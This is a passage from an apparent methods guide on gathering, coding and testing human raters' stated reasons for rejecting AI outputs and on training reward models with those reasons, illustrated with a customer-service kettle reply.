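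Nakashima and colleagues gave each refusal one primary code, which makes the percentages add up to 100 but has the same drawback as asking raters for one main reason. Allowing several codes is better, with a way to link those that matter only in combination, such as the effusive apology and the sales offer. Each code should also have a direction, since one rater may find a reply too long and another too short.

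### Coding comments with a language model

Keyword rules are easy to apply but miss many reasons. For example, the automatic search in the PRISM analysis found only about a fifth of requests about length. A language model can detect a complaint even when its wording is unfamiliar.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used models both to draft the codes and to apply them. The researchers showed 7,434 Americans AI responses on controversial issues such as gun control, and asked for ratings and a written comment on each. More than 2,400 of the ratings were very low. The researchers gave GPT-5 a random sample of 200 comments that accompanied these low ratings and asked for 10 to 20 common reasons, each described in enough detail to use for coding. They repeated this three times and merged the results by hand into 22 reasons. A smaller model then labeled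 every comment with whichever of the 22 reasons it contained.

That model was given the participant's comment but not the AI response. Stray and colleagues wanted it to record only what participants had noticed, and a model given the response might have added other faults. The design also preserved reasons that couldn't be found in a response's text, such as a general distrust of AI, which was expressed in 13% of the negative comments on the AI systems' default responses.

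| Complaint | Default responses | Responses arguing for one side | Responses presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Oversimplified | 43% | 39% | 45% |
| Ignored the user's view or context | 26% | 24% | 23% |
| Confusing or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| False balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The percentages are shares of the negative comments on each type of response. The 45% in the top row is surprising, because those responses always had one paragraph for each side. Participants may have found one paragraph weaker than the other, or the model may have applied the code to too many comments. For default responses, the shares of all 22 reasons add up to 311%, or about three reasons per comment, even though comments only had to be 60 characters long. A developer who gets results like these should have people code a few hundred of the comments without seeing the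 model's answers.

Using several models as coders reduces random errors, but the models may share biases. Irrelevant information can also influence the explanations models give for their choices. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, had 14 AI models choose which of two passages better matched a literary style and justify the choice. They then repeated the comparisons with the human and AI authorship labels swapped. Three models coded the justifications using six criteria, and the researchers accepted a code if at least two models agreed.

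In 1,204 pairs of justifications, the judging model mentioned whether the passages had followed a formal rule, such as avoiding the letter "e", both before and after the labels were swapped. In 30% of these pairs, its argument about the rule switched to favour the other passage, though neither text had changed. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in a science fiction passage under one set of labels and called them excessive under the other. A model that codes raters' comments therefore shouldn't be given information about which system wrote the output.

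### Reasons that a model guessed

If raters leave no comment, a model can guess why they rejected an output, but its guess looks the same as a category assigned to a rater's own comment. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, 2026) used a model this way on data from a public website where an AI system reviews research papers. Users saw 27,587 of the system's review comments and voted on 690, downvoting 283. Gemini 3 Flash then read each downvoted comment alongside the paper and chose one of six likely reasons.

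| Reason assigned by the model | Share of downvotes |
|---|---|
| The comment reported a problem that didn't exist | 38.5% |
| The comment was correct, but the user dismissed it | 22.3% |
| The problem was real but trivial | 17.3% |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 15.2% |
| The comment was about text garbled in file conversion | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 0.4% |

The instructions had useful rules for borderline cases. For example, meaningless garbled characters belonged under file conversion, but an error that changed a number or a name counted as a correct catch. The researchers checked 26 of the labels by hand and agreed with 23. All three disagreements were about whether a correct comment was trivial or important. One user had cast 41 of the downvotes, and without that user's paper the share of non-existent problems fell to 33.9%.

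These checks show that the model judged the comments reasonably well, but not that it identified the users' reasons. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed those reasons, although their abstract calls the results "complaints". Most of the categories depend on whether the comment was right, so a user who downvoted a correct comment for being rude or repetitive would count as dismissing a good point. A simple control would be to run the same instructions on the 407 upvoted comments, without revealing how users had voted. If the model found that a third of those also described non-existent problems, such errors would hardly explain the downvotes.

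A developer could still use guesses to decide which repairs to test, but shouldn't add them to the reasons that raters gave.

### Codes in hospitals and software projects

Requiring a reason doesn't ensure that people give one. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* covers 291,890 overrides at U.S. veterans' hospitals. Doctors had to enter a reason to override a critical alert, but 53% of the entries were "no reason provided". Only 20% of the reasons for overriding critical alerts were useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders.

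*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found much the same at two Saudi hospitals that used an eleven-item menu. Staff gave no reason for 38% of overridden alerts and chose "physician approved override" for another 43%, which doesn't explain why the alert was overridden. They typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC".

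A precise-sounding code can also mean different things to different people. At an American teaching hospital, intensive care staff could override an alert as an "inaccurate warning". *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) compared 93 of these overrides with the patients' records:

| Type of alert | Overrides checked | Justified |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
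| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |
| All three | 93 | 61 (66%) |

All 15 warnings about drug interactions were accurate. The doctors may have thought that close monitoring in intensive care made the danger irrelevant, but they couldn't explain this because the software didn't accept a comment with a code. Even the 66% is a generous estimate of how often the code was right, because the reviewers judged the decision to override, not the choice of code. In 30 of the 40 justified allergy cases, the patient had already tolerated the drug, and the system had a separate code for that.

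Maintainers who refuse AI-written code often give no reason either:

| Study | Refused pull requests | No reason found |
|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | From five AI agents and human programmers | 67.9% |
| *On the Use of Agentic Coding* | From Claude Code | 64.1% |
| *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* | AI-written and related to security | 38.8% |
| Peralta and colleagues | From five AI agents, with human comments | 33.1% |

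The differences are partly due to which requests the researchers included and what they counted as evidence. Peralta and colleagues left out requests without human comments and accepted failed automatic tests as evidence. This leaves fewer rejections with unknown reasons, but even when code failed a test, the maintainer may have refused it for another reason.

Peralta and colleagues attributed 35.7% of refusals to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to causes unrelated to quality, such as duplicated work or inactivity. A list of reasons for raters should likewise have a code for rejections that aren't about the output, such as those made by clicking the wrong button. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), only 1.8% of refusals mentioned distrust of AI-written code. Distrust may be more common, since maintainers who don't trust AI have little reason to write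 a detailed comment.

### When raters have different reasons

Suppose five raters all reject the kettle reply. Two object to the wrong deadline, one to the missing link, one to the sales offer and one to the informal tone. A majority vote on the verdict would record a rejection, but a majority vote on the codes would record no reason, because no code has three votes. Recording only the most common code would keep the objection to the deadline, but three of the five raters would still reject the reply after the shop corrected it. If the shop also added the link, the reply would pass by three votes to two, and the merged record would not include the remaining objections to the sales offer and the tone.

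In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), five people judged whether each AI answer about a news article was complete and explained why. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.33. For one answer, some raters chose "missing minor information" and others chose "missing major information", although several mentioned the same omission in their explanations, that Sherpas might not return to work. In another case, two raters chose "missing major information" but meant different omissions. A majority vote would exaggerate the disagreement in the first case and hide it in the second.

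Some disagreements have a right answer. If only one rater in five objects to the refund deadline, that rater may be the only one who knows the policy, so the developer should check the policy rather than count votes. For matters of taste, such as whether a tone is too informal, it is better to keep every rater's reason and report how many raters share it. The same property can attract both praise and complaints. Many of Stray's participants liked responses that presented both sides, but one rejected such a response about school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

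### A record for the kettle reply

A useful record keeps the rater's judgement and words separate from anybody's interpretation of them. This one is for the original kettle rater.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Kettle reply, version 1, stored in full with the customer's message |
| Rater | Rater 17, customer service specialist |
| Judgement | Unacceptable, judged on its own |
| Question | "Why did you reject this reply?", shown after the verdict and before any list |
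| Rater's own words | "Wrong deadline. Also, don't grovel and then try to sell me a toaster." |
| Versions rejected in tests | Wrong deadline only; effusive apology and sales offer only |
| Repairs accepted in tests | Deadline and apology; deadline and sales offer |
| Minimal reason sets | {A} and {E, F}; no others if rejection is monotone |
| Code list | Version 3 |

The codes go in a second table, with one row for each reason:

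| Code | Passage | Severity given by the rater | Who assigned the code | Basis | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "within 14 days" | 5 out of 5 | Two people, independently | Rater's words | Enough for rejection alone |
| Tone and unwanted promotion, linked | "we are so terribly sorry"; the toaster sentence | 4 out of 5 for the pair | Language model, confirmed by a person | Rater's words | Enough together, harmless separately |
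| Missing content | None, because the link is absent | Not rated | Language model | Guess from the reply | Not part of any reason |

The last row is a plausible guess that turned out to be wrong. Without the "basis" column, it would count as a third complaint from a rater who never mentioned the link. Most records won't have test results, and those should have "not tested" in that cell, since an empty cell could also mean somebody forgot to fill it in.

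Keeping the rater's exact words after coding lets someone apply a better list of codes later. Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their scoring guide after collecting the explanations, then had GPT-4 use it to turn the raters' labels and explanations into scores out of 100. On a test sample, these scores differed from the mean of three experts' scores by an average of 8 points. The version number of the code list is also worth recording. If "tone" included sales offers in version 2 but not in version 3, complaints about tone will appear to fall even if raters object to the same things.

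## Checking the reasons in a dataset

Even a carefully coded dataset can contain many reasons that had nothing to do with the rejections. Developers can check for this in several ways. The cheapest is to ask some raters the same question twice. The most expensive is to collect enough judgements to train two prediction models and compare them. Each check misses some kinds of error.

### Asking again later

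A developer can show raters some of the same outputs a few days later, with their earlier answers hidden, and ask again for the verdict and the reason. Repeating one output in 20 adds only 5% to the cost.

Raters don't always give the same verdict twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of AI replies twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, but only 59% where they had called it slightly better. The paper therefore tested its models only on the "much better" judgements. It makes sense to limit the study of reasons to such judgements too, since a rater's explanation for a verdict they soon reverse is probably not worth much.

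*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. About 400 people completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Every session repeated six comparisons, with the patients and their features reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages. If everyone were equally inconsistent, two answers by the same person to the same question would differ about 11% to 32% of the time.

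Some participants relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, which isn't necessarily carelessness. They may have been tired or have worked out what they cared about, but Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone.

A rater's reasons can also change without being wrong. The kettle rater might correctly blame the deadline on Monday and the apology with the sales offer on Thursday. A reason that is consistent but wrong is a more serious problem, because retesting won't catch it. A rater who always blames the missing order number will pass every retest, even if something else led to the rejection.

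The gap between sessions shouldn't be too long. Cash and Oppenheimer waited only a day or two, partly because inconsistent people are more likely to drop out of a longer study, which makes the remaining answers look more reliable than they are.

### Agreement when raters give several reasons

If several raters rejected the same output, a developer can measure how far their reasons agree. Raters who give several reasons will often agree on some and not others, so the measure should give credit for partial overlap. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, describe a method from 1981 that does this. If one rater gives the set of reasons $S$ and another gives $T$, their overlap is the number of reasons they share divided by the number that at least one of them gave:

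$$o(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

The correction for chance is the one in Cohen's kappa, $(P_o-P_e)/(1-P_e)$. Here $P_o$ is the average overlap between raters who judged the same output. $P_e$ is the average overlap between all pairs of sets in the data, whichever rater and output they came from. Suppose two raters reject three replies:

| Reply | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
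| 1 | Deadline, sales offer | Deadline | 1/2 |
| 2 | Deadline | Deadline | 1 |
| 3 | Tone | Tone, sales offer | 1/2 |

The average overlap is 0.67. The six sets form 15 pairs with an average overlap of 0.36, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.48. If only identical sets counted as agreement, kappa would be 0.17. When neither rater gives a reason, the overlap is zero divided by zero, so the developer has to leave those outputs out or treat "no reason" as a code.

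This method ignores codes that neither rater chose. Moons and Vandervieren propose another measure that counts a shared blank as agreement. It works out the observed agreement $P_{o,c}$ and the chance agreement $P_{e,c}$ for each code $c$, then combines them:

$$\kappa=\frac{\sum_c (P_{o,c}-P_{e,c})}{\sum_c (1-P_{e,c})}$$

For the three replies above, the result is 0.50, about the same as before. The values for the individual codes are more informative. The raters agree perfectly about the deadline and the tone, but kappa for the sales offer is −0.5 because each rater mentioned it only where the other didn't.

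Two raters' "no" answers to the same item are good evidence that they agree, but two blanks on a tick-all-that-apply list are not, because a blank may be an oversight. Long lists make this problem worse. In an example from *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences. Pairs of annotators agreed on 91% of the yes-or-no decisions, mostly because both had left a type unmarked. Three standard formulas that correct for chance agreement gave scores of 0.23, 0.83 and 0.90. Nobody had used 20 of the 31 types, and dropping those lowered the highest score to 0.65 but left the lowest unchanged. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the formula in advance and also reporting results for each label.

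Even real agreement doesn't prove that the reasons are true. If people explain themselves from common sense, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, raters who share a culture will tend to give the same explanations. For example, if everybody believes that a good customer service reply quotes the order number, five raters may all say they rejected a reply because the number was missing, even though none of them would have accepted it with the number included. Guidelines can have the same effect by teaching raters which faults to mention. Adding more raters with the same beliefs would raise the agreement without showing whether the reasons are true.

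Low agreement on reasons can be harmless, since raters may reject the same reply for different reasons. The developer has to change something to find out whether a reason is true.

### Repairing the named feature

The most direct way to test a rater's reason is to remove the feature they named from the output and ask for a new judgement. This takes at least one careful edit and one more judgement for each rejection, so most developers will only be able to test a sample.

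A control is essential because some raters will accept a reply they previously rejected even if nothing important has changed. This is especially likely in a sample of rejections, which includes every reply that raters rejected by mistake or on a whim. Suppose raters accept 45% of replies after a developer repairs the named feature, and 15% of unchanged paraphrases. The repair then accounts for about 30 of the 45 percentage points. With 200 replies in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22 to 38 points. A second useful control is to repair a feature that the rater didn't name. If raters then accept just as many replies, the stated reasons don't identify the faults that matter.

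A single reply is harder to interpret, because the rater may have had other reasons for rejecting it, as the kettle rater did. A second version helps, in which the named feature is the only fault left:

| Named feature repaired, other faults left | Only the named feature left | Interpretation for a monotone rater | Kettle example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | The feature is the only reason | The deadline, if the sales offer is already gone |
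| Rejected | Rejected | The feature is enough alone, but there is another reason | The deadline in the original reply |
| Accepted | Accepted | The feature matters only together with another fault | The sales offer, if the deadline is already correct |
| Rejected | Accepted | The feature is irrelevant, or another reason hides its effect | The order number or the sales offer in the original reply |

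Only the last row is ambiguous. To resolve it, the developer has to find and repair the other reason, then test the named feature again.

The repair test can reveal when a reason that all raters give doesn't affect their decisions. But its results depend on how good the edit is, and it can only test concrete features, not qualities such as insincerity. It also measures the rater's current judgment of the reply, which may differ from the original one if the rater stopped reading early the first time.

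### Estimating weights from many judgements

If a rater has judged many outputs, a developer can estimate what influenced them without editing any particular rejected reply. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the usual method is logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{reject})}{P(\text{accept})}=\beta_0+\sum_k \beta_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is 1 if feature $k$ is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\beta_k$ is the captured weight of that feature for this rater. A weight of 0.7 means the feature roughly doubles the odds of rejection. For comparisons between two replies, each $x_k$ becomes the difference in feature $k$ between them. When raters give scores, it helps to compare only replies to the same request, as Chen and colleagues did, so that the analysis doesn't attribute a low score to the reply's features when the cause was a difficult request. They also controlled for the position of each reply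 on the screen and the model that wrote it.

The developer then asks the rater how much each feature mattered and calculates the correlation between the stated and captured weights. Cash and Oppenheimer had people divide 100% among the attributes and told them to think back to the choices they had just made instead of saying what they considered important in general.

Classic studies often used more than 100 judgements per person. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is at least ten of the rarer verdict for each feature, so the eight kettle features would need at least 80 rejections and 80 acceptances. Keswani and colleagues fitted eight features to 60 comparisons per session, but the models they fitted to different sessions were sometimes inconsistent with each other. Cash and Oppenheimer managed with 14 choices per person by using a hierarchical model, which makes each person's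 estimates more stable by using data from the rest of the group. Their simulations suggested that this approach needs about 200 people.

The PRISM data had too few conversations per person to estimate each person's weights reliably. Weights from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. When Chen and colleagues simulated participants with stable preferences, the correlations were almost as low, and doubling the differences between the simulated people raised them to no more than 0.13. The reasons people gave for their choices were far more consistent, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76. A mismatch between a rater's weights and stated reasons would therefore be little evidence of whether those reasons were accurate.

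Unreliable estimates also limit how well the stated and captured weights can match. The highest correlation to expect is roughly the square root of the product of their retest correlations. For Cash and Oppenheimer's participants this is

$$\sqrt{0.76\times0.47}\approx0.60$$

The correlation was 0.54, so the participants may have known their priorities much better than that figure suggests. The true limit is higher if people's priorities really changed between the two sessions.

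The effects of features that usually occur together are also hard to estimate. If every reply with a sales offer also has an effusive apology, no number of judgements can separate their effects. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the developer needs about five times as many judgements as with unrelated ones, because the correlation multiplies the variance of each estimate by roughly $1/(1-0.9^2)$. The best remedy is to show raters altered versions in which the features vary independently. Keswani and colleagues did this by choosing most of their patients' features at random, which is much easier with a table of numbers than with prose.

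The equation also adds up the features' separate effects, which doesn't match how the kettle rater judges. Suppose each feature appears at random in half the versions. An effusive apology then raises the rejection rate from 50% to 75%, and so does a sales offer. If the apology appears in 90% of versions instead, the offer raises the rejection rate by 45 points and the apology still by 25. The offer now looks far more important, though the rater's rule treats the two alike. Adding a term for the combination, $x_Ex_F$, helps if the developer suspects that the combination matters.

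*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) proves that a linear model can rank criteria in the wrong order when the true rule is more complex and the examples are unbalanced. The paper assumes only that improving one criterion never lowers the overall score, the counterpart of monotone rejection. Its method fits a flexible function that satisfies this assumption and stays close to a linear one if the data support it. On hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, the method reduced the avoidable part of the prediction error by up to 69% relative to linear regression, though the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. It estimates what a group of evaluators values, so it suits a large dataset better than a single rater.

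Developers can also use this method to find individual records to inspect. Kitch and Shah looked for reviewers at a machine learning conference whose overall score didn't fit their ratings for contribution, soundness and presentation. A developer could look for raters who give a reply high marks on every criterion and then reject it.

### Predicting new judgements

Reasons that describe a rater's real standards should help predict what the rater will reject next. To test this, the developer trains one model without the reasons and another with them, then compares their accuracy on judgements that neither has seen. The reasons must come from outputs other than those used in the comparison, because a reason such as "wrong deadline" reveals that the rater rejected the output it describes.

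The model without reasons should be as strong as possible. In the PRISM analysis, a simple model that ignored individual differences ranked 65.8% of reply pairs correctly. Adding the reasons people had given in other conversations lowered this by 0.17 percentage points, and the most useful personal information raised it by only 0.13 points. A better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. If the reasons had raised the simple model's accuracy by half a point, the developer might have credited them with information that a better model could get from the text.

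A lack of improvement doesn't show that the reasons are false. If nearly all raters reject wrong deadlines, the model will learn this from their verdicts, and a true comment about deadlines adds nothing. Improvement can also depend on what is being predicted. Some kinds of personal information helped Chen and colleagues predict the scores but not the order of the replies. A developer who wants to know whether a rater will find an output acceptable should therefore test how well the model predicts that verdict.

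Prediction accuracy is also a poor way to find bad labels. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels in a training set, a reward model's accuracy on new comparisons fell by less than one percentage point.

### Swapped choices as an audit

A developer can also test whether raters notice when the form shows them a choice they didn't make. Wu's experiment, in which people missed most such swaps, can serve as a template. Participants also had to justify some of their real choices, so a request for a reason didn't reveal a swap. The software kept the list of swaps on the server, where participants couldn't find it.

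An audit like this can compare two designs, such as one that keeps both replies on screen and one that hides the rejected reply. If raters object to far more swaps when both replies stay visible, that design probably makes them check what they are explaining. But the audit can't identify which of the reasons they give for unswapped replies are false.

It also requires lying to people about their own decisions. Wu's participants consented to the study without knowing about the swaps. Afterwards they read a full explanation and could withdraw their data without losing their pay. A company that does this to its regular raters should offer at least the same, but the raters may still distrust the software from then on, and they will know about the trick next time. It would be more honest to warn raters that some screens will contain errors, and Vogel's findings suggest that many would still miss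 the swaps.

The reasons that raters give for swapped choices should not enter the dataset. The deception can't have affected the original verdicts, which came before it, but it may affect later ones. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face preferred it in later choices, and in which reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. The safest approach is to run the audit as a separate batch and discard all its labels.

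### Symptoms and likely faults

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reverse many verdicts when asked again | Close calls or an unclear question | Analyse only strong judgements and reword the question |
| Verdicts stay the same but reasons change | Several true reasons on a form with room for one | Let raters give every reason |
| Agreement is high overall but low for the codes that raters use | Shared blanks on a long list | Report each code separately |
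| Raters consistently name a feature, but repairing it never helps, even after other reasons are gone | A mistaken theory about their own judgements, possibly learned from the guidelines | Stop using that reason to decide what to fix |
| Repairs rescue no more replies than a paraphrase does | Inaccurate reasons, other reasons that remain, or faulty edits | Check the edits, then test versions with only the named feature |
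| Captured weights differ between two halves of a rater's judgements | Too few judgements, or features that occur together | Collect more judgements on versions in which features vary independently |
| A feature passes the repair test but has no captured weight | The feature rarely varies in the dataset, or matters only in combination | Add examples with and without it, and a term for the combination |
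| Reasons improve a weak prediction model but not a strong one | The text already contains the same information | Judge the reasons by the repair test instead |
| Raters justify replies they didn't choose | Inattention, or a form that hides the other reply | Keep both replies on the screen and mark the choice |

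## Training models on stated reasons

Developers can use a rater's reason to repair one reply or to help train a model that judges or writes thousands of others. Researchers have used reasons as extra labels for a reward model, as features that distinguish one case from another, and as written explanations that a model learns to produce. These methods rely on different assumptions about raters, and an incomplete answer that is harmless in one can do serious damage in another.

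### Labels for single features

A reward model normally learns only which of two outputs a person preferred. Peng and colleagues also asked which output was better on each feature, such as the colour or smell of a mushroom. Their reward model gives every feature its own score and adds up the weighted scores:

$$r(y)=\sum_j \theta_j\,r_j(y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in output $y$, $r_j$ is the score for that value, and $\theta_j$ is the feature's weight. Training minimises a mixture of two losses, each summed over all the comparisons:

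$$L=(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{output}}+\beta\,L_{\text{feature}}$$

$$L_{\text{output}}=-\sum\log P(y_w\text{ beats }y_l),\qquad L_{\text{feature}}=-\sum\sum_j\log P(u_j\text{ beats }v_j)$$

The first loss is small when the model predicts people's choices between whole outputs. The second is small when the model predicts their choices between two values of one feature, where $u_j$ is the value people preferred and $v_j$ is the other. Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula. Peng and colleagues got the best results with $\beta=0.5$, which gives the two losses equal weight.

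The second loss helps when two features always occur together, since separate questions about each can show which one a rater minds. However, raters can't answer that they are indifferent, so a rater who doesn't care about bullet points has to invent a preference.

Peng and colleagues also asked people to describe which features had mattered, and inferred that any features people didn't mention were irrelevant. If so, swapping two outputs' values for an unmentioned feature shouldn't change which one the person prefers. The method makes these swaps in every possible combination and gives each new pair the original label. Peng and colleagues used only the values in the original pair, which they considered more cautious than trying every possible value of the unmentioned features.

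The first test of the method used simulations in which a program answered every question correctly according to a known rule about mushrooms with six features. The rule depended on one, three, or all six features. Reward models that learned from both feature questions and swaps needed the fewest comparisons, and those that learned only from choices between whole mushrooms did worst. The advantage was largest when few features mattered, presumably because swapping then creates more new comparisons. In a second test, people described what somebody wanted from a flight, and GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The combined method again did better than whole-output comparisons.

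Finally, 36 people in three groups of 12 each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. The first group only compared mushrooms, the second also compared every feature, and the third did both and described the important features. Reward models trained on the third group's answers performed best. The second group took significantly longer than the first and found the task harder, but the third group did not, even though it had the most to do. With such small groups, this may well be chance, so the study is weak evidence that descriptions take raters little effort.

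The study is even weaker evidence about the accuracy of raters' reasons. The researchers gave participants a scoring rule, taught them to calculate with it, and asked them to choose accordingly. The participants therefore knew exactly which features mattered, whereas real raters may not.

### Reason tags for a robot

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used people's reasons to train a reward model for a simulated robot that had to drive to a goal around obstacles. For each of 350 pairs of paths, people chose the better path and could tick several reasons for their choice, such as safe clearance, a shorter route or smoothness.

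The reward model had two outputs that shared a layer of the network. One scored the path and the other predicted which reasons people would tick. Nayak and colleagues trained both at once:

$$L=L_{\text{preference}}+0.2\,L_{\text{reason}}+0.001\,L_{\text{penalty}}$$

The penalty discourages scores that are very large or that jump from one moment to the next, and it doesn't involve reasons. To find out which part of the formula helped, the researchers trained four versions of the reward model and used each to train robots. The robots also received a reward for completing the task, and the learned human reward was given a weight of either 0.1 or 0.2 relative to it. Three annotators then compared the robots' paths without knowing which version had produced them.

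| Reward model trained on | Robot reached the goal (weight 0.1) | Robot reached the goal (weight 0.2) | Annotators preferred its path (weight 0.1) | Annotators preferred its path (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Preferences and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Preferences and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Preferences, reasons and penalty | 78.3% | 73.3% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

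Using reasons clearly worked better than using preferences alone. But the penalty helped at least as much on all four measures, and it doesn't require anyone to give a reason. Adding reasons to the penalty improved the success rate at the lower weight and reduced it at the higher one. The network trained on only 315 comparisons, so the reason tags may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting, which almost any sensible constraint might do. Shuffling the tags between comparisons would have tested this.

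The training treats an unticked reason as a "no". This is a weaker assumption than Peng and colleagues make, because the path's score can still depend on a feature that nobody ticked.

### When an unmentioned feature matters

We can't assume that the features the kettle rater leaves out are irrelevant. Suppose the rater compares the original kettle reply with one that has none of the eight features, prefers the second, and gives only the wrong deadline (A) as the reason. This answer is honest and correct, since the wrong deadline is enough for rejection. It is also incomplete, because the rater would have rejected the original for its other features even if the deadline had been right.

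The method now assumes that the other seven features don't matter. Swapping them in every combination creates $2^7-1=127$ new comparisons, including these:

| Features swapped | Features of the reply labelled better | Features of the reply labelled worse | What the rater would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original comparison) | None | A, B, C, D, E, F, G, H | Accept the first and reject the second |
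| E, effusive apology | E | A, B, C, D, F, G, H | Accept the first and reject the second |
| E and F, apology and sales offer | E, F | A, B, C, D, G, H | Reject both |

The last comparison labels a reply with an effusive apology and a sales offer as the better one, although the rater finds both replies unacceptable and has never compared them. The same problem affects all 32 new comparisons in which both features move to the preferred reply, about a quarter of the total. The cautious version of the method doesn't prevent this, because the harmful values come from the original pair.

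The effect on the reward model is worse than you would expect from a quarter of the labels being bad. Across the original comparison and the 127 new ones, each unmentioned feature is in the better reply exactly half the time. A reward model that adds up the features will therefore give all seven of these zero weight. If a developer trained the shop's assistant with this model, the assistant would learn to quote the right deadline, but the training would not discourage it from apologising effusively and advertising a toaster.

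This problem couldn't appear in the simulations because the program always named every relevant feature. For a monotone rater and a clean preferred reply, the new labels are all correct if the named features are enough for rejection on their own and repairing them makes the rejected reply acceptable. The deadline meets only the first condition. The deadline and the sales offer together meet both, so a rater who named those two but not the apology would cause no false labels.

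A developer can check these conditions before swapping anything, using the repair test and a version that keeps only the named features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping may also be difficult in text, for example when the feature is toxicity.

*Masked IRL* (2025) applies a similar idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. A language model infers from a person's instruction which parts of the situation matter, and training makes the reward ignore the rest. The method also uses the demonstrations to clarify ambiguous instructions, which could recover some of what a person left out. But if the language model still misses something that matters, the reward will ignore it too.

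### Asking what distinguishes two cases

A developer can avoid drawing conclusions about unmentioned features by asking a narrower question. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues proposed one way to do this in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018). A program classifies examples one at a time and justifies each decision by pointing to a similar earlier example. For instance, it might classify a seahorse as a mammal based on its similarity to a horse. The person responds only if the decision is wrong, giving the correct answer and one feature that separates the two examples. Here, the person could say that a seahorse is a fish and that, unlike a horse, it lives in water.

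The feature only has to separate a group of fish that includes seahorses from a group of mammals that includes horses. It doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, so it doesn't matter that whales also live in water.

The program keeps a list of rules and a default answer for examples that no rule covers. If the default answer is wrong, the program adds a rule based on the feature the person named. If an existing rule is wrong, the program narrows it to exclude examples like the new one. For example, the program might default to accepting because it has already seen the kettle rater accept a reply with none of the eight features.

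| Round | New reply | Program's decision | Rater's correction | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All eight features | Accept, like the clean reply | Reject, because the deadline is wrong | Reject if A |
| 2 | E and F | Accept, like the clean reply | Reject, because it has a sales offer | Reject if A; reject if F |
| 3 | F only | Reject, like the reply in round 2 | Accept, because the apology is brief | Reject if A; reject if both E and F |

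After three mistakes, the program has learned the kettle rater's exact rule, including that the apology and the sales offer matter only together, even though the rater named just one feature at a time. In round 1, the rater gave the same incomplete reason that misled the swapping method, but it did no harm here because the program inferred nothing about the other seven features.

Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the program makes at most $m^2$ mistakes if the examples fall into $m$ groups, everything in a group has the same correct answer, and a single feature separates any two groups with different answers. The limit holds because the program never has more than $m$ rules, no rule has more than $m$ conditions, and every mistake adds one condition. The program can't do much better in the worst case, since some sequences of examples force it to make at least $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ mistakes.

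The kettle rater's verdicts fit into four groups. Two contain rejected replies: those with the wrong deadline, and those with both the effusive apology and the sales offer. The other two contain accepted replies, which have the right deadline and lack the apology in one group and the offer in the other. The limit is therefore 16 mistakes, and it would be the same if the list had 8,000 features instead of eight. The developer doesn't need to list features in advance, but does need a reliable way to check future replies for the features that raters name.

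In a small demonstration, the program sorted 101 animals into seven classes and made 14 mistakes before it got everything right. Another program took the person's place and chose at random among the features that distinguished the two animals. Dasgupta and colleagues expected a human teacher to choose better. That may be true for animals, but a rater who compares two replies with many differences has to know which difference mattered. Citing an earlier reply that is almost identical to the new one would help, because there would be fewer wrong features to choose from.

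### How many mistakes a wrong feature causes

Suppose the kettle rater blames the missing order number (B) in round 1 instead of the deadline. The program learns to reject any reply without an order number, and later wrongly rejects one that the rater accepts. If the rater then explains that this reply differs in having the correct deadline, the program narrows its rule to replies with both faults. Later it wrongly accepts a reply that has only the wrong deadline, and learns to reject those too. The wrong reason causes two extra mistakes but no lasting harm.

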